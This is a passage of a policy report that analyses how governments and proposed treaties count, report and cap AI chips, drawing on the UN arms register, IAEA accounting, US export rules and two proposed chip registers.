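| 2025 | 75 | | |

The 2024 figure comes from UNODA's note of February 2026. UNODA's yearbook, the source of the 2023 figure, gives 65 for 2024, and late reports may explain the difference. Even in 2025, about three in five of the UN's 193 members sent no report. From 2013 to 2015, between 27 and 39 percent of each year's reports arrived by the deadline.

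About three-quarters of the fall in reports to the UN arms register between 2007 and 2012 came from the loss of nil reports, in which countries declare that they made no transfers. Countries with transfers to report dropped out much less often. Losing nil reports still damaged the Register, because a country that sends no report might have imported nothing or might be concealing a large purchase. To make reporting easier, the UN now accepts a nil report that stays valid for three years if the country plans no transfers in that time. Something similar could work for countries with few AI chips, but three years would be far too long, because their stocks could grow eightfold in that time if they doubled each year.

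Many governments also support the Register without reporting to it. Of the 163 countries that voted for at least one of the UN resolutions supporting it in 2011 and 2013, 69 sent no report from 2011 to 2015. Of the 96 that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 sent none. Some lacked the staff or records to compile a report, and others may have doubted that the Register was relevant to their security. In the Middle East, one of the regions where arms build-ups cause most alarm, only Lebanon and Qatar reported between 2012 and 2015.

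UN experts estimated in 2016 that the Register covered around 90 percent of international arms transfers. Coverage is this high because a few countries export most of the weapons, and exporters name the buyer in their reports even if the buyer doesn't report. The number of countries reporting exports held steady at about 31 a year after 2011, while the number reporting imports fell from 42 to 27. AI chip making is even more concentrated than arms exporting, so a few exporting governments could document most of the chip trade.

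### When the exporter and the importer disagree

If both countries report, anyone can compare their figures. Suppose country A reports that it exported 50,000 chips to country B, and B reports that it imported 42,000. At least one figure is wrong or measures something different, but the gap doesn't show which.

The UN experts described two practices that could produce such gaps in arms reports. Some governments report the exports they have licensed instead of those that took place, and a buyer may cancel an order after the seller gets the license. Others leave sensitive items out of their reports. Timing can also produce a gap, if A records a shipment in December and B receives it in January. The 8,000 chips may also have gone somewhere else on the way. There seems to be no published rate of mismatches in the Register, so it is hard to say how common each cause is.

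The IAEA handles the same problem more thoroughly than the UN Register, where follow-up depends on whether a government chooses to ask. IAEA staff match each recorded shipment with a receipt, and twice a year they send countries the results and ask about any shipments that don't match. The two countries must also agree on the point at which responsibility passes from one to the other, so material in transit always belongs to exactly one country's account. If the destination isn't under IAEA inspection, the exporter has to arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer within three months.

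Comparing two countries' reports takes little effort and makes lying harder, because a country that gives a false figure needs its partner to repeat it or stay silent. But matching figures don't show where the chips are now. If A ships 50,000 chips to B and both countries report the shipment truthfully, their figures will match even if smugglers later take 8,000 of the chips to country C. Inspectors would discover the loss only by counting the chips left in B. This is one reason a compute declaration between the United States and China might need accounts from third countries as well.

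### From movements to a total

Trade reports alone can badly misstate a country's stock. If the country with 900,000 arrivals imported 500,000 of those chips and made the other 400,000 itself, a register like the UN's would show 500,000 chips coming in and 40,000 going out, a net gain of 460,000. The books imply a stock of 1,800,000, almost four times as many. The register leaves out the 1,000,000 chips the country already had and the 400,000 it made, as well as the 60,000 retirements, which partly offset those omissions.

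The missing opening inventory matters less each year if the stock grows quickly. Chips from before the first report make up g^(−n) of the total after n years of complete reports on arrivals, by the earlier formula for the age of a stock. At a growth factor of 2, that share is 50 percent after one year and 12.5 percent after three. At 3.3, it is 30 percent and under 3 percent. The Register has never had this advantage, because armies keep tanks and aircraft for decades. Two states that couldn't agree on an opening count of chips could start by reporting arrivals and have a fairly good total within about three years.

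The error from omitting domestic production doesn't shrink in the same way. If a country always makes half of its new chips and reports only imports, its reported total will settle at about half the true total.

Even quite poor reports of arrivals can still give a more accurate total than an old snapshot. The next table compares the last full count, left uncorrected, with a running total that starts from the same count but misses some of the arrivals, for a stock that doubles every year and from which no chips are retired.

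| Years since the last full count | Old count is too low by | Running total that misses 5% of arrivals is too low by | Running total that misses 20% of arrivals is too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 3.8% | 15% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 4.4% | 17.5% |

The running total's percentage error can never exceed the percentage of arrivals it misses. A count that was accurate a year ago misses every chip that has arrived since, so its error is five times that of a running total that missed one in five of those chips.

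This advantage depends on the stock growing. If a country with 3,000,000 chips bought 1,000,000 a year and retired the same number, its stock would stay level and the last full count would remain correct. A running total that recorded every purchase but no retirements would be a third too high after one year and twice the true stock after three.

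## United States rules for counting and capping AI chips

The IAEA and the UN Register both rely on governments for their figures, and a government can report on chips only if companies give it the data. Since 2023 the United States has written several rules that would require companies to report chips or would cap how many they could export. The rules differ in their units and reporting intervals. Officials dropped the two most detailed rules before most of their requirements took effect, so those two are better evidence of how the government would design a count than of how well one works.

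### Quarterly reports on large clusters

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, which is a group of machines joined by fast network links. The reports would give the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed detailed rules in the Federal Register (2024). The rules relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense.

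The proposal covered clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. It also covered any training run of more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the speed threshold would complete 10^26 operations in about a month if it averaged 40 percent of its peak.

BIS did not specify how many bits the numbers in an "operation" should have. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the reporting threshold was about 50,500 H100s if 8-bit operations were counted and 101,000 if 16-bit operations were counted. A company with 70,000 H100s in one cluster could have used the 16-bit count to argue that it didn't need to report.

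Companies would have had to notify BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October of anything they planned for the next six months. A company planning to acquire a large cluster on 1 September would have had to report it in April, four and a half months ahead. BIS would generally have had three to six months' warning, provided that companies planned early enough and kept to their plans. None of the arms-control or nuclear systems described above gives such long notice of routine changes. A stock that doubles every year grows by 41 percent in six months, so six months' notice of arrivals would reveal that much growth before it happens.

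After each notification, BIS would have sent the company questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. In each of the seven quarters after it first reported, a company with nothing new to report would also have had to confirm this. This would have avoided the UN Register's problem with missing nil reports.

The system would still have been a poor basis for a national total. A company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would have reported none of its 400,000 chips. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in 2024. Companies had to report new clusters but not the closure of old ones. They also had to report each cluster's location and computing power under the order, but the four topics BIS listed for follow-up questions were all about AI models. The list wasn't exhaustive, so BIS could have added questions about hardware.

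Companies had until 11 October 2024 to object. BIS asked them in particular whether quarterly reports were too frequent, whether the thresholds were right and how it should store information that it called "extremely sensitive", so it presumably expected complaints on those points. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours for each of 15 companies. That is little work for companies that spend billions of dollars on chips, and keeping the information secret was probably the more serious concern.

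AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as still a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have finished the rule. The government did get answers to one mandatory survey, which BIS sent in January 2024 to companies it thought were developing the largest models.

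### A unit for chip performance

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exemptions and allocations that depended on the destination and the buyer. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranked it among the Biden administration's most ambitious economic and technological policies.

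It measured chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, a unit that earlier export controls had also used:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each operation

An H100's TPP is 990 × 16 at 16 bits or 1,980 × 8 at 8 bits, about 15,800 either way. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 proposal. BIS settled two other questions that could have led companies to report different figures for the same chip. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as chip makers do, and it ignored the higher speeds that some chips reach when many of the numbers are zero.

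Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,800 converts it to H100e, but the two units can disagree. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the rule uses the highest score. A hypothetical chip that performs 5,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 15,000 trillion at 4 bits would have a TPP of 60,000, equal to 3.8 H100e. Judged by its 8-bit speed alone, it would count as only 2.5 H100e. The gap will widen if designers keep adding speed at 4 bits, and a treaty that used either unit would need to specify the formula in advance.

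### A fixed total for each country

The Diffusion rule put few new restrictions on companies from 18 partners, among them Japan, Britain and Taiwan. It left the strict existing controls on China and other countries under American arms embargoes unchanged. Each of the remaining countries got an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100e

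The number of chips that this permitted depended on the model.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.32 | 156,000 |
| H100 (2022) | 1.00 | 50,000 |
| B200 (2024) | 2.53 | 19,800 |

BIS capped the total performance of the chips a country could buy, rather than the number of chips, so that buyers could not multiply their capacity by waiting for better models. A country could buy fewer chips of a new, faster generation, but their combined capacity would be the same. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the US government assurances about how it would protect the chips.

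BIS would have tracked each country's allocation by adding up the licenses it granted, although the rule's term for the allocation, "cumulative maximum installed base", sounds like a cap on the standing stock. The count began in January 2025, so it left out every chip already in the country. Licenses can also overstate deliveries, as they do in some countries' reports to the UN Register. Chips that were lost, broken, moved or resold no longer counted toward the allocation, but the rule's explanatory text gives no procedure for reporting them. Without one, BIS would have known much more about the chips licensed to a country than about the chips it had lost or stopped using.

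The allocation also excluded small orders and chips in transit through factories or warehouses, and companies vetted by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had separate, much larger limits. A country with two vetted companies could have hosted 690,000 H100e by early 2027, with only 50,000 of them under the national allocation. According to its website, BIS planned to publish each country's progress on a "Country Allocation Dashboard", which would not have shown a country's total stock of chips.

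### Company limits that rose each quarter

Vetted companies from outside the partner group could install a rising amount of capacity in each country where they operated. The rule gives the limits in TPP, and the other columns are conversions.

| Quarter | Limit (millions of TPP) | H100e | If all the chips are B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | 15,800 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 23,700 |
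| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 31,600 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 39,500 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 47,400 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 67,200 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 87,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 106,700 |
| 2027 Q1–Q4 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 126,500 |

Each quarter's limit was a cumulative total. BIS set the limits about 12 months behind its forecast of the cluster size developers would need to train the most advanced models. The limit tripled in the first year and rose eightfold over two years, an average growth factor of 2.8 per year. A company that started with 40,000 H100s and replaced them all with B200s within a year could have had only 19 percent more chips at the end, although its permitted capacity had tripled.

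BIS set no limits beyond 2027 and planned to review its limits every year, because it could not predict national security needs or the industry's progress that far ahead. American officials were therefore willing to commit to only about two years of scheduled increases.

BIS set percentage limits for vetted companies based in the United States or a partner country. Such a company could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner group and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company with 2 million H100e could put 140,000 in one country outside the group. If its holdings grew by a factor of 3.5 in a year, as those of the largest American companies recently did, the limit would rise to 490,000 without any change to the rule.

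A percentage limit doesn't go out of date as stocks grow, but it requires two accurate totals for the same date. Suppose a company has 2 million H100e worldwide, including 150,000 in one country, but only 120,000 of those are running. The country's true share is 7.5 percent, which is over the limit, but it appears to be 6 percent if the company counts only running chips there and all delivered chips worldwide.

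### What companies had to report

The reporting duties depended mainly on the size of the order and the kind of buyer. A company outside the embargoed countries could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a license. It had to certify to the seller that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the export. The seller also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and the buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit. BIS would have had reports from both sides of these sales, as the UN Register does when both the exporter and the importer report.

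For larger orders, the license application served as the report and had to include the total TPP and a real purchase order. Vetted companies from the partner group had to give 180 days' notice before exporting chips to a new data center. Manufacturers could ship chips abroad for assembly or storage without using up a country's allocation, but they had to record how many entered and left each facility and update the records at least every six months. This record-keeping is the closest of these duties to the IAEA's material balance.

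Companies were to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). BIS promised to formally rescind and replace the rule, the firm reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026 but kept the exception for manufacturers.

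The delay left exporters unsure which parts still applied. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told them they still needed licenses to supply Chinese companies' operations outside China, because that requirement predated the Diffusion rule.

### Sales to China as a share of American sales

In January 2026 BIS tried another way to limit volume. It had normally refused licenses to sell advanced AI chips to China, but under a new rule (Federal Register, 2026) it began to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200, at about 40,000 TPP, does not. According to the rule's summary, the policy applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule was published.

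A seller's total shipments of a given chip to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half its total shipments of that chip to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s for use in the United States since the chip's launch, it can apply to ship up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would equal about 500,000 H100e, a quarter of the capacity that Epoch AI attributes to China at the end of 2025. If Nvidia ships another 200,000 for use in the United States, the limit for China rises to 600,000.

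This limit follows American demand for each model, so BIS does not have to forecast growth. But it stops rising once American customers move on to better chips. Most had done so by late 2025, so the H200's limit may be close to its final level, even though the total American stock of AI chips is still growing quickly. The limit also never falls, because scrapping H200s does not reduce the total used to set it.

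The seller has to tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped for use in the United States. This can be hard to establish because server makers and resellers may handle a chip before it reaches its user. Applications must also list the chip's memory capacity, its peak power and the speed of its links to other hardware, which the H100e leaves out. Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller says. Under the earlier rules, officials would have had to rely on the maker's data sheet alone.

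### Counting by customer

A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country. The Diffusion rule mostly regulated where chips were and who owned them, but the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, in the week of the Shenzhen summit, depends on who uses them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting around export controls through data centers in third countries.

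An exporter now needs a license for advanced AI chips if it knows that the data center receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. Operators must add up the capacity they provide at data centers that share work as a single system, even if the buildings are far apart. A data center that already serves such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue doing so.

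Under this rule, a chip's legal status can change without the chip moving. Suppose an operator in Malaysia buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The new contract requires a license, even though the number of chips in Malaysia hasn't changed. An operator therefore has to know its customers' parent companies and keep a running total of the computing capacity it provides to Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. Existing sales records could supply much of this information, but a government would find it harder to check than a shipment.

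The threshold could also encourage operators to rearrange their networks. A hundred unconnected data centers could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies, 70,000 in total, and all stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the hardware that serves Chinese customers. It also suggests that companies comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

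### Which limits aged fastest

Limits set as fixed totals became outdated fastest. The next table compares the Diffusion rule's country and company limits with Epoch AI's estimates of all AI chips sold worldwide. The figures for 2026 and 2027 assume that the world total grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

| | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World total (millions of H100e) | 6.7 | 20 | 50 | 130 |
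| Country allocation (50,000 H100e) | 0.75% | 0.25% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Limit for one vetted company in one country | 0.60% | 0.50% | 0.54% | 0.25% |

The country allocation would have shrunk by about 95 percent relative to the world total in three years. This was partly deliberate, since BIS wanted the low national limits to push companies to apply for vetting. The company limit kept pace with the world total for two years and would have fallen behind only when its scheduled increases ended. BIS wrote the schedule before the growth happened, so it forecast the growth quite well.

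The 2024 cluster threshold went out of date just as quickly. As chips improve, a fixed reporting threshold covers more of the stock, which adds paperwork but makes the count more complete, whereas a fixed cap eventually forbids almost everything. If the company with ten clusters of 40,000 H100s replaced them one for one with B200s, each cluster would have about 101,000 H100e and would exceed the threshold even on the stricter reading. The 1.4 million H100e that xAI plans for Colossus 2 is 28 times the threshold on the looser reading. At 40 percent of its peak speed, that site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a day.

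Fixed limits on individual chips also become tighter as chips get faster. The ceiling of 21,000 TPP in BIS's January 2026 rule is about half the TPP of a B200, and will be a smaller fraction for Rubin and later chips. The November threshold of 12 million TPP already covers fewer than half as many B200s as H100s. Morrison Foerster's account mentions no schedule for raising that threshold.

### Duties to a government and declarations to a rival

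All of these rules impose obligations on companies, which the US government can enforce by demanding records and seeking penalties in American courts. Under a compute declaration, the United States would report to China, which could not fine it for a false figure or subpoena its files. China could only complain, ask for an inspection or stop supplying its own figures, as the United States stopped supplying data to Russia after Russia suspended New START.

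Companies also gave information to BIS on the understanding that it would stay secret. The Defense Production Act bars officials from disclosing what they collect under it unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. Officials could have used the cluster reports to compile an American declaration, but they could not simply have passed the reports on. A national total might be easier to release than a list of sites. But at most 15 companies were reporting, so a well-informed rival could probably have guessed some of their individual figures from the total.

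The two 2026 rules mostly collect information about chips that leave the United States or serve foreign customers. They don't track where a chip goes after delivery, a gap that the Chip Security Act is meant to close. American officials could compare a Chinese declaration with the H200 exports they had licensed. They would have much less data for an American declaration, because none of these rules has required American companies to report the total computing capacity they hold in the United States since Trump revoked the 2023 order.

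## Two proposed registers of AI chips

The American rules would not have shown how many AI chips the country holds, because they covered only large clusters or chips bound for foreign sites and customers. Two registers proposed by researchers would track nearly every chip from the factory to its destruction. Baker described the first in an appendix to his 2023 study of nuclear inspections. He wanted to find out whether nuclear methods could work for chips, and he stressed that the register was "not a policy suggestion".

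Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the second register in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, and they do want states to adopt it. Their draft treaty would halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The register would help enforce the halt, but states could adopt a register without a halt. Both proposals combine a list of existing stock with reports of changes to it, as New START did.

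### Baker's chip accounts

Under Baker's scheme, states would ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory had a unique identifier. They would tell an international organization where each chip was and what it could do, and update this information regularly, though Baker doesn't say how often. They would do the same for the machines that make the chips. Chips suited to data centers would be allowed only in factories, data centers, warehouses and destruction plants, or in transit between them, with a time limit on the journey. If inspectors found a large number of these chips anywhere else, that would be a violation, whatever the owner's explanation.

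To check the list, inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce those chips. An operator who had secretly sent a chip elsewhere might claim to have shipped it legally the week before. Baker therefore suggests requiring each site to keep a chip for a minimum time before shipping it on.

Inspectors would also look for chips that aren't on the list. They would count the chips in server rooms, read some of the identifiers, and watch the exits so that staff couldn't carry chips out of a room before the inspectors reached it. At the factories, instruments on the machines would measure output, and auditors would compare it with purchases of materials. If a factory reported 100,000 chips but had used enough material for 120,000, it would have to explain the difference.

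### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Suppose that a register lists N chips and k of them are missing. If inspectors check one chip at random, the probability that it is present is 1 − k/N. If they check n chips, the probability that all of them are present is (1 − k/N)^n. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, this has to fall to 10 percent:

n = ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − k/N) ≈ 2.3 × N/k

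Baker's formula is a slight variant of one that Shavit (2023) derived in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* for monitoring large training runs. For a 95 percent chance, the multiplier is 3.0, which gives the sample of 360 chips in the earlier example of a nuclear-style account.

Baker assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips for a year. He deliberately set N at 2.5 billion, far above the real number. At Epoch AI's estimate of $43,000 per B300, that many chips would cost more than $100 trillion. The first row of the table uses a total close to the number sold by September 2025.

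| Chips in the register (N) | Checks to find one of 100,000 missing | Checks to find one of 10,000 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 460 | 4,600 |
| 2.5 billion | 58,000 | 580,000 |
| 5 billion | 115,000 | 1.15 million |

If N doubles, the number of checks needed doubles too. Inspectors still have to check the same share of chips, about one in 43,000 if 100,000 are missing. If they kept to 58,000 checks, their chance of finding a missing chip would fall from 90 percent to 68 percent after one doubling and to 44 percent after two.

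The number of checks needed also grows as chips get faster, because a violator can hide the same capacity in fewer chips. About 39,500 B200s have the capacity of 100,000 H100s, and finding one of 39,500 missing chips takes two and a half times as many checks as finding one of 100,000. So if a violation means hiding a fixed amount of capacity, the number of checks rises with the stock's total capacity. Epoch AI most recently found that this total was growing 2.6-fold a year.

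Baker also assumes that a violation lasts a year, so his figures include only one round of checks a year. States that wanted to catch a diversion within three months would need four rounds, or about 230,000 checks with his N and the larger k. Inspectors must also choose chips at random from the whole list. If they visited only a few convenient data centers, the formula would no longer apply, and an operator could list the missing chips at a site they never visit.

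### The draft treaty's register

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban most training runs above 10^24 operations. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it, and a technical body would keep the register. Article V applies to any group of chips with more than 16 H100e, or with more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips are in one place or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would have to register anything. The reporting threshold in the American proposal of 2024 was at least 3,000 times as high. The company with ten clusters of 40,000 H100s could have reported nothing under that proposal, but would have to list every chip under the treaty.

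Each state would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to submit its register. The register would have to give the location, type and number of the chips, how they connect to each other, and their serial numbers where available. After that, the state would send an updated register at least every 90 days.

It would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad. The technical body would have to approve the transfer beforehand, and inspectors could watch it. An operator couldn't explain a missing chip by claiming to have shipped it recently, because the technical body would have a record of the approval. Emergency transfers for safety or security could go ahead first, with notice given as soon as practicable.

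Article V sets a deadline for the first register but, unlike the IAEA's rules, no common date for the count. If one state counted on the first day of the period and another on the last, and both stocks were doubling every year, the first state's figure would be about 20 percent too low by the time both registers arrived. Adding a sentence that fixes the date would solve the problem.

The 120-day deadline also looks optimistic given the timetable in the proposal's appendix. Under that timetable, authorities find clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100, but take up to two years to find the smallest. The first registers would therefore probably omit many small clusters, although most chips are in large clusters and would appear quickly.

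### How far the register would drift

Without any reports in between, a stock that doubles every year grows by 19 percent in the 90 days between updates:

2^(90/365) = 1.19

At a growth factor of 3.3, the stock grows by 34 percent in 90 days. But the technical body would know about most arrivals in advance. Under Article VI, its monitors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to its installation in a registered cluster. Factories that the monitors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Officials could add the approved deliveries to the last register and keep a running total that was wrong only by what they missed. The table shows how far the true stock would exceed each figure after 90 days if no chips retire.

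| True stock exceeds | g = 2 | g = 2.5 | g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last register by | 19% | 25% | 34% |
| A running total that misses 20% of arrivals by | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| A running total that misses 5% of arrivals by | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

The next register would then show the missed arrivals, if the state listed them. Every 90 days, officials could do a material balance like the IAEA's and use serial numbers to trace any difference.

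These rules would produce a lot of paperwork. If the world installed 20 million chips a year and each notice covered 1,000 of them, the technical body would have to approve about 55 deliveries a day. New START generated about seven notifications a day, and those needed no approval. Article V makes no exception for repairs, so an operator might have to wait two weeks to send a faulty server back to its manufacturer. A workable version would probably let operators report routine repairs afterward, in batches.

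The treaty might also slow the growth that causes the drift. Article VI lets the United States and China limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year, leaving enough to replace old chips and allow "modest expansion" for approved uses. If the stock grew by 10 percent a year, it would increase by 2.4 percent in 90 days. The ban on large training runs would presumably reduce demand for chips, though people would still need them to run existing models.

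Retirements would matter more if the stock grew slowly, as in the earlier case of level purchases. If chips last six years and the stock grows by 10 percent a year, operators retire 56 chips for every 100 they add, compared with 1.6 for every 100 if the stock doubles every year.

### Storing old chips or certifying their destruction

Under Baker's scheme, inspectors would watch operators destroy old chips by an agreed procedure, and cameras would record when no inspector was there. This is meant to catch a state that claims to have melted its chips but has moved them to a secret site. As an alternative, he suggests requiring operators to store old chips for a set period before destroying them, so that the chips would be unusable or obsolete by the end.

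The evidence on service life is an argument against storing retired chips, unless they are stored for a very long time. If rents for six-year-old A100s kept falling at the recent rate, they would take another five to seven years to reach running costs, so an operator that retired one at that age might have to store it for at least five years. Even that may not be long enough, because a government with a secret AI program wouldn't need its chips to make a profit.

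A better test of whether chips are obsolete is what a large number of them could do together. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 A100s could complete a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, in about a week. A run of 10^26 operations would take them two years. Whether old chips are dangerous may thus depend on the limit a rule sets.

Storage could make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability threefold each year. If that continued, a chip stored for five years could come out able to do work that would have needed 243 times as many operations when it went in. Their treaty would restrict research on algorithms partly for this reason, but a simple compute declaration would not restrict it.

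Under the draft treaty, broken, surplus and decommissioned chips all count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Nobody may destroy a chip without oversight or sell salvaged parts without special permission. The burden of proof is therefore on the owner. A state that tried to hide part of its stock by claiming to have scrapped it would need a certificate for each chip, and any chip without one would stay on the list.

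The rule makes the register too high whenever certification falls behind. If chips last six years and nobody ever obtained a certificate, the register would eventually overstate the working stock by 1.6 percent in a country whose stock doubled every year, and would show more than twice the true number in a country whose stock grew 10 percent a year. This could mislead a rival about the state's computing capacity, so the register should list working and retired chips separately.

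Inspectors couldn't attend every breakdown. If H100s failed at the rate recorded on the Delta supercomputer in Illinois, a site with 100,000 of them would lose about two a day. Operators could lock broken chips in a sealed cage and destroy them every few months with an inspector present. The draft leaves the approved methods of destruction to an unwritten annex.

Accidents need a different rule because they may leave no chips to inspect. Shavit proposes an investigation whenever an owner reports that many chips have been lost or destroyed beyond recognition. Such losses should be rare, so a state that reported several warehouse fires would attract attention.

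### Cost

To show that tracking millions of chips one by one is affordable, Baker compares it with nuclear inspection. He estimates that IAEA inspectors check about 165,000 items a year, 25,000 of them seals. His chip inspectors would check between a third as many and three and a half times as many, even with 2.5 billion chips in the world. If each check put 100 chips out of use for a day, he estimates the loss at 0.006 percent of world output, on the extreme assumption that AI chips produced all of it. His figure for interruptions from nuclear inspections is 0.002 percent. He calls these numbers extremely rough, and he treats anything less than ten times the nuclear cost as roughly similar.

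The comparison leaves out some potentially large costs. Baker assumes inspectors can measure a factory's output without interrupting production, and says costs could be much higher if they can't.

He also argues that inspections would stay affordable as the stock grew, because the world couldn't double a stock of 2.5 billion chips without becoming much richer. This may be true at that scale, but so far the number of chips has been doubling every year while the world economy grows by a few percent. If that continued, the number of checks would rise 125-fold before the stock reached 2.5 billion.

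Shavit's estimate shows how quickly this could happen. Assuming a world stock equal to about 30 million H100s, he calculated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could detect a training run of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The world may have the equivalent of 50 million H100s by the end of 2026, for which the same calculation gives about 390 inspectors, and about 1,000 a year later. An inspectorate of 1,000 would still be small for an industry that sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips every quarter, but it would have to recruit and train people very fast.

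The draft treaty would cost much more than Baker's scheme because it also requires continuous monitoring of what the chips are doing. Owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100e might have to move them into larger, guarded buildings and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but accept them because they think a race to superintelligence could kill everyone. States that don't share that view would be unlikely to accept such costs just to count chips. They wouldn't have to, because inspectors can verify a cap on chip ownership by checking only that there are no large undeclared clusters, as Baker and colleagues point out, and can ignore what the declared chips are used for.

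### Commercial secrets

A register would show a rival where a company's chips are and how they connect to each other. The rival could work out from repeated updates how fast the company was expanding and which suppliers it preferred. Inspectors inside the building might learn more, or leave something behind.

Baker replies that states have accepted similar risks with more sensitive technology. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Under New START, a soft cover hid the design of the warheads while inspectors counted them. The IAEA has put cameras near centrifuges with secret designs, with precautions such as a ban on live transmission. Baker thinks similar precautions would deal with most of the concern about chips, once engineers have developed secure ways to inspect them. For the most nervous owners, Shavit suggests removing the storage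 drives from a server and taking the server to a neutral site, so that no inspector enters the data center.

These precautions protect what is on the chips better than they protect the list itself. Article X of the draft treaty requires the technical body to guard commercial and state secrets, but also to give the United States and China everything it receives, including the registers, without filtering. Each of the two governments would therefore receive the entries of the other country's companies. The IAEA, by contrast, keeps a country's accounts from other governments. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that neither power would trust the other without checking for itself, and they list the leakage of sensitive information among the treaty's disadvantages.

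States could reduce the leakage by exchanging only national totals and leaving the detailed list with the technical body. Inspectors would still need the list to draw their samples, but they could report only the number of chips they failed to find. Each government would then have to trust the inspectors, which the draft is meant to avoid.

### Chips made before the register

New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories make them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They think states could set up a register of owners and locations in under a year. But they note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Many of these chips reached their owners through resellers, and some through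 smugglers.

One response is to register new chips and let the older, untracked ones fade in importance, as Shavit expects them to when newer chips get faster. Growth rates partly support this expectation. If capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made after the register began would account for half of total capacity within nine months and 90 percent within two and a half years.

Scher and colleagues reject this argument because, they say, the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, however small their share of the total becomes. If authorities never found 1 million of the 20 million H100e that companies had bought by the end of 2025, the missing chips would be less than 1 percent of the world total by the end of 2027, assuming growth continued. They could still complete a prohibited run of 10^24 operations in about 17 minutes, on the draft's assumption that chips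 train at half their peak 8-bit speed. Shavit's answer is good enough for a state that only wants an accurate total, but not for one that fears a secret project.

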